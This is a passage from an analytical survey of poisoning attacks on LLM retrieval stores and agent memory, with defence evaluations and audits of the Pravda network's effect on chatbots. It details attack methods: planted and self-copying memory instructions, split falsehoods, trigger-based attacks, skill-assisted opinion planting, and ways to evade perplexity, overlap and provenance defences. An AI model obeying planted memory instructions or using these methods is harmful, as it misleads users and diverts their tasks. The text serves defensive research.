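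Agents can also copy poison. When an agent follows a retrieved instruction, the memory may record what the agent did, which creates a second entry with the same content. Yang and colleagues compared snapshots of the memory to distinguish original entries from later copies. With the tuned instruction, 63 per cent of the sessions in which A-MEM returned poison included at least one copy, and 13 per cent included only copies. Deleting the original entry after it has spread is therefore not enough to clean the memory.

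In mixed series of up to 60 sessions, the agent with four of the five systems followed the instruction less often after 30 sessions than in the first ten. With Letta, the rate stayed at about 15 per cent. Letta gives the model a block of core memory in every session, so an entry that gets into this block no longer has to compete for retrieval.

The researchers then filled the memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation before the attack. This left the writing step almost unchanged, but the poison competed with more memories for retrieval. Its retrieval rate fell by more than 30 percentage points in A-MEM and Memora. In Letta it fell from 56 to 8 per cent, and the agent never followed the instruction. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core block. The retrieval rates in the table are therefore high partly because the memory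 was empty when the attack began.

Even in the filled memory, the attack's success rate depends on how it is counted. With Memora, the agent followed the instruction in only 5.3 per cent of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45.2 per cent of the task series. The rate per series would matter to an attacker who needs one diverted payment, while the rate per task would matter to one who wants to disrupt as many tasks as possible.

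The attack also did some unintended general damage. Poisoned agents that used A-MEM, Graphiti or Mem0 answered questions about earlier, unrelated conversations less accurately. With Letta and Memora, the difference was not significant.

### Harm that needs several entries

An attacker can also split a falsehood across several entries. One note might say that the library has winter hours, another that they began in October, and a third that the library closes at 1 pm in winter. None states that the library closes at 1 pm this Saturday, but a model that receives all three would conclude that it does.

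Gao and colleagues compared this method with single entries and with entries that act only in a certain context. They ran their benchmark of 1,227 cases on ten models and three kinds of memory. Without poison, the models answered 94.4 per cent of the questions correctly. The table shows how often the final response matched the attacker's target, both with no defence and when each entry was checked for safety and consistency before storage.

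| Poison | No defence | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| One openly harmful entry | 45.4% | 4.8% |
| Several entries that combine | 51.7% | 22.5% |
| An entry that acts only in a certain context | 76.7% | 27.8% |

The three rows use different cases, and the test for the third always supplies the context that activates the entry. The table therefore doesn't show that one method is better than another in general use.

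Splitting the falsehood makes retrieval harder because the memory must return all the pieces together. If it returned each of three pieces 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would return all three about half the time. Exposure, which requires only one poisoned entry, would overstate the danger. In the tests with screening, 39 per cent of the split attacks were stored but failed because the memory didn't return every piece at once. When it did, the pieces caused the harmful response in 84 per cent of cases.

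Gao and colleagues also removed retrieved entries and measured how much the response changed. If $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the changes from removing two entries separately, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change from removing both, the interaction between them is

$$\Omega_{ij}=\Delta_i+\Delta_j-\Delta_{ij}$$

In the library example, removing any one note breaks the conclusion, and removing two does no further damage. If a broken conclusion counts as a change of 1, the interaction is $1+1-1=1$. Two notes that each stated the whole falsehood would give $0+0-1=-1$, because either could replace the other. The measured average for the split attacks was 0.176, which is consistent with the harm depending at least partly on the combination of notes.

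The consistency check stopped nearly all the single entries and Karunanidhi's screening stopped none, but the two results are compatible. Gao and colleagues define those single entries as ones whose harm is already visible at the time of writing, whereas a wrong number of playlists is less conspicuous. A check could compare that number with the one already in memory, but a contradiction alone wouldn't show which entry is false, because facts about a user can change. Of LongMemEval's 500 questions, 78 are about such updates.

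### Harm from true experiences

Some agents store general lessons drawn from their experience, and an attacker may be able to corrupt those lessons without planting anything false. Suppose a support agent merges duplicate tickets several times with good results, each time within a single customer account. If it concludes that merging similar tickets is safe, it may later merge tickets from different customers.

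Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, built 1,016 cases around decisions of this kind and tested six models. In three of their attacks, every experience is genuine:

- the attacker changes the mix of situations the agent learns from (scope);
- the attacker influences which experiences the agent keeps (selection);
- the attacker changes the order in which the agent processes them (order).

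The results include only questions that a model answered as intended both without memory and with a clean memory. On multiple-choice questions, scope attacks changed 47 to 71 per cent of these answers to the attacker's choice, depending on the model. Selection attacks changed 52 to 84 per cent, and order attacks changed 37 to 95 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted all three types of attack best, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did worst.

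In the selection attack, the attacker chooses which four of about nine experiences the agent keeps. On questions that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had answered as intended with a clean memory, it gave the intended answer 29 per cent of the time with the attacker's four experiences and 96 per cent of the time with the full set. The extra evidence in the full set may explain some of that gap, but the gap shows that the lesson depends heavily on which experiences the agent discards.

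The order attack needs a different baseline, because a random order also changes answers. DeepSeek gave the intended answer 42 per cent of the time with the attacker's order and 78 per cent of the time with a random order. More than a fifth of the answers therefore changed without any attacker, which suggests that the way the agent updates its memory is already fragile.

A corrupted lesson concerns one kind of decision, but it can affect questions whose wording the attacker never saw, because the agent applies it wherever it seems to fit. After a scope attack, DeepSeek still gave the intended answer to 99 per cent of questions within the original situation but only 27 per cent of those outside it.

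Pan and colleagues made these changes themselves and did not test whether an outsider could make them. Controlling which experiences an agent keeps, or the order in which it processes them, may require more access than posting a misleading web page. The rates measure how sensitive the agents are to such changes, not how often a real attack would succeed.

### Attacks that wait for a trigger

AgentPoison, an early attack on agent memory from 2024, tunes its trigger so that questions containing the trigger fall close together in the retriever's vector space, near the planted records. This raises $r$ in the earlier formula, the cosine between otherwise unrelated questions, so that one planted record can be close to all of them.

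*MemVenom* applies the same idea to agents that browse the web and search their memory with a screenshot of the current page. The trigger is a small visual mark on the page. The poisoned memory consists of linked entries. One matches screenshots with the mark, another contains the attacker's goal, and a third pushes the agent to put that goal before the user's. Only the first has to resemble the screenshot, because retrieving it also retrieves the entries linked to it. The attacker can therefore change the goal without retuning the trigger.

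Across three agents, four models and four goals, the memory returned the poison for more than 90 per cent of marked pages in 47 of the 48 combinations. The full attack succeeded in 23 to 99 per cent of cases, so what the agent did with the poison varied much more than retrieval. *MemVenom* also compares the attack with adapted versions of AgentPoison and of corpus poisoning, the general attack by Zhong and colleagues. These are the results for two of the agents with the model Qwen3-VL-8B:

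| Attack | SeeAct: poison retrieved | SeeAct: full attack | ReAct: poison retrieved | ReAct: full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus poisoning, adapted | 47.3% | 19.5% | 69.3% | 38.0% |
| AgentPoison, adapted | 90.2% | 74.3% | 96.3% | 68.0% |
| MemVenom | 96.2% | 94.0% | 97.3% | 80.2% |

With Qwen3-VL-Plus, MemVenom's lead over AgentPoison shrank to two to four points. Nearly all the figures for the full attack equal the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate at which agents acted on the poison, which suggests they were calculated rather than counted in complete runs.

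With the adapted corpus poisoning, the agent also retrieved poisoned memories on pages without the mark. *MemVenom* describes this as disrupting the memory system, but the comparison doesn't measure how many ordinary tasks failed as a result. An attacker who wants to degrade the agent in general would aim for this wider retrieval, though it is a drawback for one who wants to control a single action.

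*MemVenom* concludes that its attack largely leaves ordinary use intact, but the evidence is weak. Nearly all the scores are multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests that each is based on only 17 tasks. In one comparison, an agent completed four tasks before the poisoning and seven after. Another agent's score without poison varied between five and eight tasks from one test to the next. With this much noise, only a large amount of damage would be noticeable.

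Besides access to the memory, the attacker also needs the mark to appear on a page that the agent visits. *MemVenom* calls the attack black-box, but its method tunes the mark using the retriever's image encoder and the vectors of existing entries. Marks tuned on one encoder did work to some extent on others.

### Opinions planted through social media

The attacker in *MEMORY Wins All* chooses a topic, such as a brand or a politician, and wants an agent to express a particular opinion whenever its user asks about that topic. The agent runs on OpenClaw, a platform for personal assistants, and summarises popular social media discussions every day. The attacker posts comments that express the opinion but don't give the agent any instructions. The attacker also publishes a skill, an add-on that tells the agent how to summarise the discussions, which the user has to install.

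Across seven models, between 91 and 99 per cent of answers on average took the attacker's side, compared with 11 to 42 per cent without an attack. The comparison without an attack matters because an agent asked to choose between two brands will sometimes favour the attacker's brand anyway. A test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows which parts of the attack produced the effect:

| Set-up | Brands | Celebrity rumours | Politics | Public figures |
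|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 27% | 45% | 8% | 6.5% |
| Comments only | 22% | 6% | 3% | 13% |
| The skill also selects the comments for storage | 83% | 14% | 85% | 84.5% |
| The skill also records which topics they bear on | 100% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

An attacker who could only post comments would have achieved little in this test. In three of the four categories, the agent took the attacker's side less often than without an attack, because the planted comments were lost among many ordinary ones. The high rates depend on the user installing the attacker's skill, which determines what the agent remembers.

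The attacker also doesn't need to match the user's wording, because the platform includes the contents of the memory file in the model's standing instructions. A stored entry reaches the model whatever the user asks, so the limits on how many questions one entry can cover don't apply. The main obstacle in a memory like this is getting the entry written. A second is that a stored entry may not sway answers the way the attacker wants. In the celebrity column, when the skill stored the comments without recording their relevance, only 14 per cent of answers took the attacker's side, compared with 45 per cent without an attack.

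The attack works less well on facts that the model already knows. The study planted support for 200 conspiracy claims about historical events, and the agent endorsed them in 28 per cent of its answers. The rate rose to 63 per cent when invented names replaced the real ones. The closing time of the Elm Street library is more like the claims with invented names, because a model is unlikely to have learned it in training.

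## Defence trials: what stops one goal and not the other

A model is less likely to repeat a planted claim when it can already answer the question correctly, so several defences prompt it to check retrieved text against what it learned in training. Others filter out suspicious entries, compare the retrieved entries with one another, or rank them by source. Each defence depends on poisoned entries having a particular property, so it fails against attacks that work without that property.

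Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences against all thirteen attacks in their benchmark. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of six of those attacks on Natural Questions. JamOracle is a jamming attack that plants text written by a language model to provoke a refusal.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG, black-box (false answer) | CorruptRAG-AK (false answer) | Prompt injection, black-box (false answer) | JamInject (refusal) | JamOracle (refusal) | AgentPoison (refusal, trigger) | Correct answers when no poison is retrieved |
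|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 88 | 94 | 85 | 87 | 99 | 99 |
| Paraphrasing | 62 | 83 | 93 | 88 | 97 | 48 | 69 |
| Perplexity filter | 60 | 89 | 94 | 85 | 88 | 100 | 96 |
| Vector-norm filter | 61 | 89 | 94 | 85 | 87 | 100 | 96 |
| InstructRAG | 57 | 62 | 41 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 98 |
| AstuteRAG | 58 | 69 | 42 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 95 |
| RobustRAG | 31 | 26 | 28 | 53 | 11 | 49 | 84 |
| TrustRAG | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 82 |

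The last column estimates how much accuracy each defence loses when there is no attack. The benchmark did not include a test of the defences on a clean store, so the estimate uses accuracy under Phantom, a trigger attack. The undefended retriever returned none of the texts Phantom planted, so this accuracy should be close to accuracy without an attack. The estimate probably overstates the loss, because Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that the undefended system had not refused, which favours that system, and because every question contains a trigger phrase that may confuse some of the defences.

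### Checking text against the model's own knowledge

InstructRAG changes the standing instruction so that the model must explain how its answer follows from the retrieved texts, judge whether they are helpful, and answer from what it learned in training if they aren't. With AstuteRAG, the model first writes down what it learned in training about the question, then merges this with the retrieved texts and answers from the result.

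Both defences nearly eliminate the refusal attacks but do much less against false answers. InstructRAG cuts JamOracle from 87 per cent to 0, but CorruptRAG-AK only from 88 to 62 and PoisonedRAG from 62 to 57. This is probably because a text written to provoke a refusal contains no answer, so a model that judges whether texts are helpful can discard it and use a genuine passage or its own knowledge instead. CorruptRAG-AK's text contains an answer and presents the correct one as out of date, so it may look like the most helpful text in the top-k. To reject it, the model would have to detect that its answer is false.

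The form of the poison doesn't explain the difference. Prompt injection and JamInject both plant an explicit instruction, prompt injection to give a false answer and JamInject to refuse. With InstructRAG, prompt injection still succeeded 41 per cent of the time and JamInject 7 per cent. Prompt injection also succeeded more often on the benchmark's other four original datasets, with the gap ranging from 57 against 28 per cent on HotpotQA to 58 against 10 on MS MARCO. Zhang and colleagues used different questions for the two kinds of attack, but that is unlikely to produce the same pattern on all five datasets.

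InstructRAG's zero for JamOracle also leaves out some errors. The system refused none of the 100 questions but answered 22 of them wrongly. On SQuAD, it refused 2 per cent, got 54 per cent right and got 44 per cent wrong. The model was probably guessing from its own knowledge. On the council's website, the same defence could replace "I don't know" with an invented closing time, which would be worse for the resident.

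A system called FLARE relies even more on the model's knowledge. The model answers first, and FLARE searches the store only if the model is not confident enough in its answer. Zhang and colleagues found FLARE strongly resistant to poisoning because it often skips retrieval, so the planted text never reaches the model. This helps with well-known facts, but a model is unlikely to have learned the Elm Street library's hours in training. FLARE would therefore search the store for them, and InstructRAG would have nothing to check the retrieved text against.

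### Different failures, similar reach

The attacks in the table differ mainly in whether they aim for a false answer or a refusal, and much less in how many questions they reach. Both jamming attacks target known questions, and none of the thirteen attacks tries to spoil every answer. The table therefore does not show that content-based poisoning is easier to stop than question-targeted poisoning.

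An attacker could fill the top-k results with irrelevant text and so degrade answers in general without provoking a refusal. InstructRAG might recognise this text as unhelpful, but it could not recover the page the text displaced. Its success against JamOracle is therefore weak evidence of how well it would cope with general disruption.

### Looking for unnatural text

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, so ordinary prose scores lower than a jumble of words. A perplexity filter removes entries above a chosen score. A vector-norm filter removes entries with unusually long vectors, because under dot-product scoring a longer vector can rank higher. On Natural Questions, neither filter changed any success rate in the table by more than two points.

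Perplexity filters fail here because a false statement in ordinary prose is as predictable as a true one. The benchmark was hardly a fair test of the norm filter, because it scores by cosine similarity, so attackers had nothing to gain from long vectors. The filter would have a much clearer signal against general poisoning of Contriever with dot-product scoring, because that attack relies on very long vectors.

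On other datasets, the perplexity filter did reduce some attacks, mostly those that tune their text:

| Attack | HotpotQA: no defence | HotpotQA: perplexity filter | MS MARCO: no defence | MS MARCO: perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 100% | 57% | 100% | 40% |
| JamOpt (refusal, tuned by trial and error) | 69% | 51% | 35% | 18% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 81% | 83% | 81% | 81% |
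| CorruptRAG-AK | 99% | 99% | 96% | 96% |

This suggests that a perplexity filter is a bigger obstacle to an attacker who doesn't know the questions than to one who does, though the benchmark wasn't designed to test this. The first attacker usually has to tune the text to the encoder, which tends to make it unnatural, whereas the second can write plain prose. The filter may not remain an obstacle for long, because an attacker can also tune for fluency. Ben-Tov and Sharif report that adapted versions of their attack got past common defences.

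For these tests, Zhang and colleagues chose thresholds at which both filters flagged almost no genuine text. Stricter thresholds would catch more poison but also remove more genuine entries.

In the paraphrasing defence, a language model rewords the question, and the system uses the new wording both to search the unchanged store and to answer. This cuts AgentPoison's success rate from 99 to 48 per cent, probably because the rewording often removes the odd phrase that serves as the trigger. PoisonedRAG stays at 62 per cent because a paraphrase keeps the question's meaning and so still resembles the planted text. BadRAG, whose trigger is a fixed phrase chosen in advance, also barely changes, going from 35 to 34 per cent.

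Rewriting did weaken the attacks on a conversational system, probably because rebuilding a question from several turns changes the wording more than a paraphrase does.

Paraphrasing may also reduce accuracy by itself. In the test where the undefended retriever returned no poison, paraphrasing reduced correct answers from 99 to 69 per cent and raised refusals from 0 to 30 per cent. Part of this change may be due to the trigger phrases in the questions, and the retriever may have found some poison after the rewording.

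### Looking for copies of the question

Black-box attackers often copy the question into the planted text, which makes the text easy to recognise. Sung and colleagues tested a filter that measures what share of the question's terms an entry contains, giving more weight to rare ones. If $w_t$ is the weight of term $t$, the overlap between question $q$ and entry $d$ is

$$C(q,d)=\frac{\sum_{t\in q\cap d} w_t}{\sum_{t\in q} w_t}$$

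The filter rejects every entry whose overlap reaches a threshold. It works down a list of 50 candidates until ten have passed or the list runs out.

With a threshold of 0.95, the filter removed every planted copy of the full question from both scientific collections, as expected, because such copies have an overlap close to 1. The harder tests are whether the filter leaves genuine documents in place and whether it stops an attacker who copies only some of the words.

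| Collection | Threshold | nDCG without attack or filter | nDCG without attack, with filter | Exposure when the attacker copies four terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.95 | 0.465 | 0.440 | 78.0% |
| SciFact | 0.40 | 0.465 | 0.082 | 5.3% |
| NFCorpus | 0.95 | 0.267 | 0.134 | 22.3% |
| NFCorpus | 0.40 | 0.267 | 0.065 | 0.3% |

On SciFact, the strict rule does little harm to the ranking, but the attacker can usually evade it by leaving out some of the question's words. A threshold low enough to catch these partial copies ruins the search. On NFCorpus, even the 0.95 threshold halves the quality of the ranking, because half of the questions have at most two terms and genuine documents on the subject often contain them all.

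The same rule could hurt the council. An FAQ page that repeats "What time does the Elm Street library close on Saturday?" above the right answer would have an overlap of 1, so the filter would delete it. Writing such pages is also the simplest way to add correct texts for a foreseen question, and having more correct texts protected the system in the experiments on document collections.

The overlap filter is unlikely to catch an attacker who targets many different questions, because one entry can't contain most of the words of each question. It is better suited to poisoning that targets a single question, and even then it only works when the attacker copies the question.

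Sung and colleagues also tried maximal marginal relevance, a method that reorders results to avoid near-duplicates. It raised the ranking score under attack on SciFact from 0.183 to 0.234, but exposure stayed at 100 per cent because the method picks the most relevant candidate first, and that is usually a planted copy of the question.

### Looking for entries that resemble each other

TrustRAG has the lowest attack success rates in the benchmark. It first groups the top-k texts by similarity and removes those that look planted, since several texts written for one question tend to resemble each other. It then asks the model to answer from the remaining texts and its own knowledge. On Natural Questions, this kept the success rate of each of the thirteen attacks at or below 6 per cent.

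TrustRAG did not fully restore the lost accuracy. On questions where the attacker wanted a false answer, it scored 68 to 72 per cent under attack, compared with a clean baseline of 82 per cent. Against the three jamming attacks, it scored 74 to 76 per cent, compared with a clean baseline of 99 per cent. The 99 per cent is inflated because the test used only questions that the undefended system hadn't refused, so the drop of 10 to 14 points on the false-answer questions is a better estimate of the accuracy still lost.

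Many of these correct answers probably come from the model's training, because the attacks often fill most of the top five and TrustRAG removes nearly all the planted texts, leaving little retrieved text to use. If so, accuracy should be lower on questions that the training covers less well. On SQuAD, TrustRAG kept false answers to 7 per cent or less, but only 47 to 53 per cent of answers were correct, compared with 93 per cent before the attack. If a resident asked about a local fact such as the library's hours, TrustRAG could remove the false time but the resident might still not get the right one.

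TrustRAG did worse when the store contained five extra correct texts per question. These texts all begin with the question, so they resemble each other much as planted texts do. Against CorruptRAG-AK, TrustRAG removed 88 per cent of the planted texts in the top five, but also 78 per cent of the genuine ones. In the attack-free estimate for this store, it removed every genuine text.

| Attack, five correct texts added | Correct, no defence | Correct, TrustRAG |
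|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG-AK | 36% | 71% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 65% | 71% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 81% | 71% |
| JamInject | 97% | 76% |
| Phantom (no poison retrieved) | 100% | 72% |

TrustRAG's accuracy on this store stays between 65 and 76 per cent across all thirteen attacks. It therefore greatly improves accuracy against the strongest attack but lowers it against the weak ones, and is worthwhile only if an operator expects frequent and effective attacks.

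Content-based poisoning would also give TrustRAG less evidence of an attack. An attacker who spreads a limited number of entries over many questions may get only one into each top-k, which would leave no group of texts for TrustRAG to detect. Zhang and colleagues did not test such an attack.

### Defences with guarantees

Success rates cover only the attacks that people have tried, whereas a guarantee covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed RobustRAG to provide such a guarantee in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers the question from each retrieved text separately, and the system builds a final answer from the keywords that rank highest across these answers. A planted text can therefore corrupt the answer based on it but can't change how the model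 reads the other texts.

A simplified vote, which is not RobustRAG's actual proof, shows what such a design can promise. Suppose every retrieved text casts one vote. Without poison, the correct answer has $a$ votes and the most popular wrong answer has $b$. At worst, each planted text pushes out one text that supported the correct answer and votes for the wrong one. After $m$ planted texts have done this, the correct answer still wins if

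$$a-m>b+m,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m<\frac{a-b}{2}$$

If all five retrieved texts support the correct answer, a vote among them still selects it despite any two planted texts. In the original Natural Questions store, usually only one retrieved text supports the correct answer, so a single planted text can defeat it and a vote could not guarantee the result.

RobustRAG still cut CorruptRAG-AK's success rate from 88 to 26 per cent on that store, even though planted texts held most of the places. This measured result is far outside anything the simplified vote could guarantee. RobustRAG did better than InstructRAG against all three false-answer attacks in the table but worse against the refusal attacks. JamInject, for example, succeeded 53 per cent of the time under RobustRAG and 7 per cent under InstructRAG. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this reversal, but it shows that refusals are not always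 easier to stop.

Without poison, RobustRAG answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly and refused 14 per cent, while the undefended system refused none. One probable cause of the refusals is that the model reads each retrieved text alone, and most of the texts don't contain the answer. Reading them separately also makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from two texts.

The limit $m$ applies to the top-k for one question. An attacker targeting only the Saturday question can plant five entries for it and exceed any limit below five. An attacker who wants to spoil answers in general has to exceed the limit for each question separately. If every answer had five supporting texts, that would take three planted texts per question or group of similar questions instead of one. By this reasoning, a vote protects better against general content-based poisoning than against an attack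 on one question, as long as the store contains several texts that support each answer.

ReliabilityRAG, by Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), also uses signals of each document's reliability. Sung and colleagues say it offers stronger protection than their own overlap filter, along with robustness guarantees. In the simplified vote, reliability would give some texts more than one vote. The limit would then apply to the combined weight of the planted texts, not their number. If the council's official page on library hours had three votes and a page from an unknown source had half a vote, the official page would outvote four planted ones. Weighted votes can therefore work when only one text is correct, where equal votes fail, provided the official page stays in the top-k and the attacker can't obtain a high rating.

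### Ranking by provenance

Karunanidhi tested a defence in his memory system, Aegis, that labels each entry by the channel it arrived through and uses the label to decide what reaches the model. What the user says is "internal", while web pages and tool output are "untrusted". The label doesn't show whether an entry is true. Since content screening stopped none of the planted falsehoods, ranking entries by label was the only defence left.

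Aegis gives each entry a score that combines similarity and trust:

$$\text{score}(m)=w_s\cdot\mathrm{sim}(q,m)+w_t\cdot\tau(m)+\dots$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}(q,m)$ is the cosine similarity between question $q$ and entry $m$, and $\tau(m)$ is 0 for an untrusted entry and 0.7 for an internal one. The weights $w_s$ and $w_t$ set the importance of similarity and trust, and the omitted terms cover matters such as the entry's age. If those terms are equal, an untrusted entry outranks an internal one when

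$$\mathrm{sim}_{\text{untrusted}}-\mathrm{sim}_{\text{internal}}>\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

The right-hand side is the largest margin in similarity that trust can outweigh. With the default weights it is $0.7\times0.15/0.60=0.175$. Karunanidhi's planted entries reused the wording of the questions and were 0.32 more similar to them than the genuine evidence was, so trust could not outweigh that advantage at the default weights. He then raised the weight of trust, which increased the margin to 0.544.

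| Setting | Margin | Correct answers | Poison among retrieved entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 85.0% | 0% |
| Attack, no provenance ranking | 0 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Attack, default weights | 0.175 | 31.7% | 20.0% |
| Attack, raised weight of trust | 0.544 | 47.5% | 8.8% |

The difference between 30.0 and 31.7 per cent could easily be due to chance. The default reduced the share of questions for which a planted entry ranked first from 100 to 87 per cent, but all three planted entries were still among the 15 that the model receives.

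The default might still help against entries that aren't shaped to one question. This is an inference, because Karunanidhi didn't test any such entries. In the earlier geometric example, one entry aimed at a whole topic had a cosine of about 0.71 with each question, compared with 0.6 for the genuine evidence. That 0.11 lead is within the default margin, so genuine evidence from a trusted channel would rank higher. The vectors that Pathak and Sharma placed around a single question exceeded their threshold by about 0.30, which is close to Karunanidhi's 0.32 and beyond the margin. A modest preference for trusted sources could stop some content-based poisoning but still fail against an attacker who knows the question. Even where it worked, the planted entry would be harmless only if it fell out of the top-k.

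### What the stronger setting removes

The raised weight recovers about a third of the lost accuracy, but the main experiment makes the setting look safer than it is. All the planted entries were labelled untrusted and all the genuine ones internal, so the label separated them perfectly. Karunanidhi ran two further tests without that perfect separation.

In one of them, he also marked 18.7 per cent of the memory as untrusted, all of it harmless conversation that contained none of the answers. Under attack, raising the weight increased accuracy from 31.7 to 70.0 per cent, so the defence didn't depend on every untrusted entry being poison. But the defence also cleared away harmless text that might have distracted the model, so Karunanidhi treats 70 per cent as an upper bound.

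In the other test there was no poison, and the genuine evidence came through an untrusted channel. Without provenance ranking, accuracy was 85.8 per cent. With the raised weight it fell to 4.17 per cent, or 5 of 120 questions, because the system retrieved none of the evidence for any question. The model said it didn't know in 96.2 per cent of its answers, so the defence had the same effect as a refusal attack.

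Karunanidhi describes the raised weight as a hard exclusion filter. It excluded all the genuine evidence, but in the main experiment 8.8 per cent of the retrieved entries were still poison, down from 20 per cent. The planted entries survived more often because their wording was closer to the questions, so the setting excluded honest text from untrusted channels at a higher rate than poison.

The loss should grow in proportion to the amount of evidence affected. Karunanidhi estimates that an assistant that gets 10 per cent of its evidence through untrusted channels would fail to answer about 10 per cent of the questions it could otherwise answer. The resident's assistant that learned the library's hours from a web page might be unable to answer a question about them, because that note would count as untrusted even if the page belonged to the council.

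He concludes that no single weight achieves both aims and proposes, but hasn't built, a cap on the share of retrieved entries that may be untrusted. The three planted entries took exactly 20 per cent of the places, so a 20 per cent cap would have let them all through. Much general disruption works by crowding out the genuine evidence, which a cap of one untrusted entry would prevent. That cap would do less against an attacker targeting one question, since CorruptRAG often needs only a single text.

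Karunanidhi considers these results the best this kind of defence can be expected to achieve, because the attacker in his trials never adapted to the ranking.

### When an attacker can change the label

Provenance ranking also assumes that an attacker can't make an untrusted entry look trusted. Louck (2026) challenges this assumption in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory against Poisoning*. As Karunanidhi summarises the argument, an attacker can hide where a claim came from in three ways:

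- the agent summarises the untrusted text, and the summary counts as the agent's own;
- a trusted tool repeats the claim;
- several planted sources appear to confirm one another.

In the library example, the assistant might read a false closing time on a web page and save it in a summary of the day's conversation. If the system labels the summary as internal, it no longer penalizes the false time.

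Louck gives a computer-checked proof that no defence based only on an entry's content or derivation history is sound against this kind of laundering. A sound defence has to bind each entry to its origin when the system writes it, in a way that later summaries and copies can't change. Louck also proves that this binding is sufficient if an entry can gain authority only through corroboration under set conditions. In Louck's tests, the design reduced attack success to zero with no loss of legitimate use.

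The guarantee requires a reliable record of origin, but it doesn't require that few of the top-k entries be poisoned. It holds whether the attacker wants to change one answer or thousands, since a claim from an untrusted web page has the same origin in both cases. But a claim with a trusted origin can still be false, for example if the council forgets to update its page and it still shows last year's closing time.

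Binding entries to their origin also doesn't determine how a retriever should use that information. Even if its labels were incorruptible, a system with Karunanidhi's raised weight would still discard genuine evidence from untrusted channels. He argues that a cap on untrusted entries and a reliable record of origin would make a defence only if combined.

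## Reports from deployed assistants and search tools

Chatbots that search the web use it as their retrieval memory, so anyone who can publish a page can add an entry. Outsiders who test these systems usually see only the answer and perhaps a few links. They can't inspect the top-k retrieved passages, and a false answer may come from a planted page, the model's training or an ordinary mistake.

### The Pravda network

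The best-known case of flooding is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that investigates disinformation, estimates that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year, according to *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Because the sites have few visitors and are awkward to use, researchers suspect that the network publishes mainly for search engines and chatbots, though nobody has published the operators' plans.

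The network's operators don't need to know how anyone will word a question or which retriever a chatbot uses. But the network promotes particular falsehoods, so this isn't content-based poisoning in the strict sense. The two audits described here covered only claims of this kind, and neither tested whether the network's mass of material made answers to other questions worse.

In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Moscow-based network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, debunked them in 48 per cent and gave no useful reply in 18 per cent.

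Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, for which they tested four chatbots in Manchester and Bern. They wanted to know whether Russian actors were "grooming" the models by seeding the web with falsehoods, or whether the chatbots were running into data voids, which are subjects with little reliable text online.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
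|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Test questions | 15 claims, each asked in three ways | 13 prompts, each put to every chatbot eight times |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported the false claim | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5.0%) |
| Answers that linked to the Pravda network | 56 (12.4%) | 34 (8.2%) |

The two audits are much closer on links than on false answers. A link suggests that a Pravda page reached the model, so they roughly agree on how often that happened and disagree about what the chatbots did next. (Links understate exposure, because a chatbot can use a page without citing it, and two of NewsGuard's ten never cite sources.)

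### How the choice of questions changes the rate

NewsGuard tested each claim with three kinds of prompt: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true and requested details, and a malicious prompt that tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting past its safeguards. The published figures combine all three, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users get false answers. If the rates were, hypothetically, 5 per cent for neutral prompts, 25 per cent for leading ones and 70 per cent for malicious ones, the average would be 33 per cent, although a person who asked a neutral question would get a false answer only 5 per cent of the time. The malicious prompts also partly measure something other than poisoning, because a chatbot can write a false story on request without retrieving a planted page.

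Alyukov and colleagues took five of their prompts from NewsGuard, and the chatbots linked to Pravda in 14 of 160 answers to these. Five more prompts asked about very specific details that appeared only in Pravda stories, and 20 of 160 answers linked to Pravda. Three concerned broad claims that the press had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers linked to Pravda. A larger share of broad prompts would therefore have lowered the overall rate of links.

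But the choice of claims can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five NewsGuard prompts, the rate on those prompts would have been 13 per cent, far below 33 per cent. The wording, the selection of chatbots and the scoring probably account for some of the rest. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether the answer confirmed the claim.

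Timing may matter too. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report, which had put corrections of several of these claims on the web. Adding correct texts weakened attacks in the laboratory, and these corrections may have had the same effect. In November, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest of two NewsGuard prompts in which ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers. Two prompts are not much evidence, and the companies may have changed their systems in the meantime.

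The 5 per cent figure is an average over very different chatbots. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 14 of the 21 false answers, while nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot. If all 34 answers with Pravda links were Copilot's, it linked to the network in about a third of its answers. Only four answers in the study used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so the other 17 false answers probably had another cause, or at least a source the chatbots didn't cite. Of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without supporting the claim, about a third treated its pages as one side of "conflicting reports". The 5 per cent figure counts these answers as correct, though they might leave a reader unsure about a claim that is plainly false.

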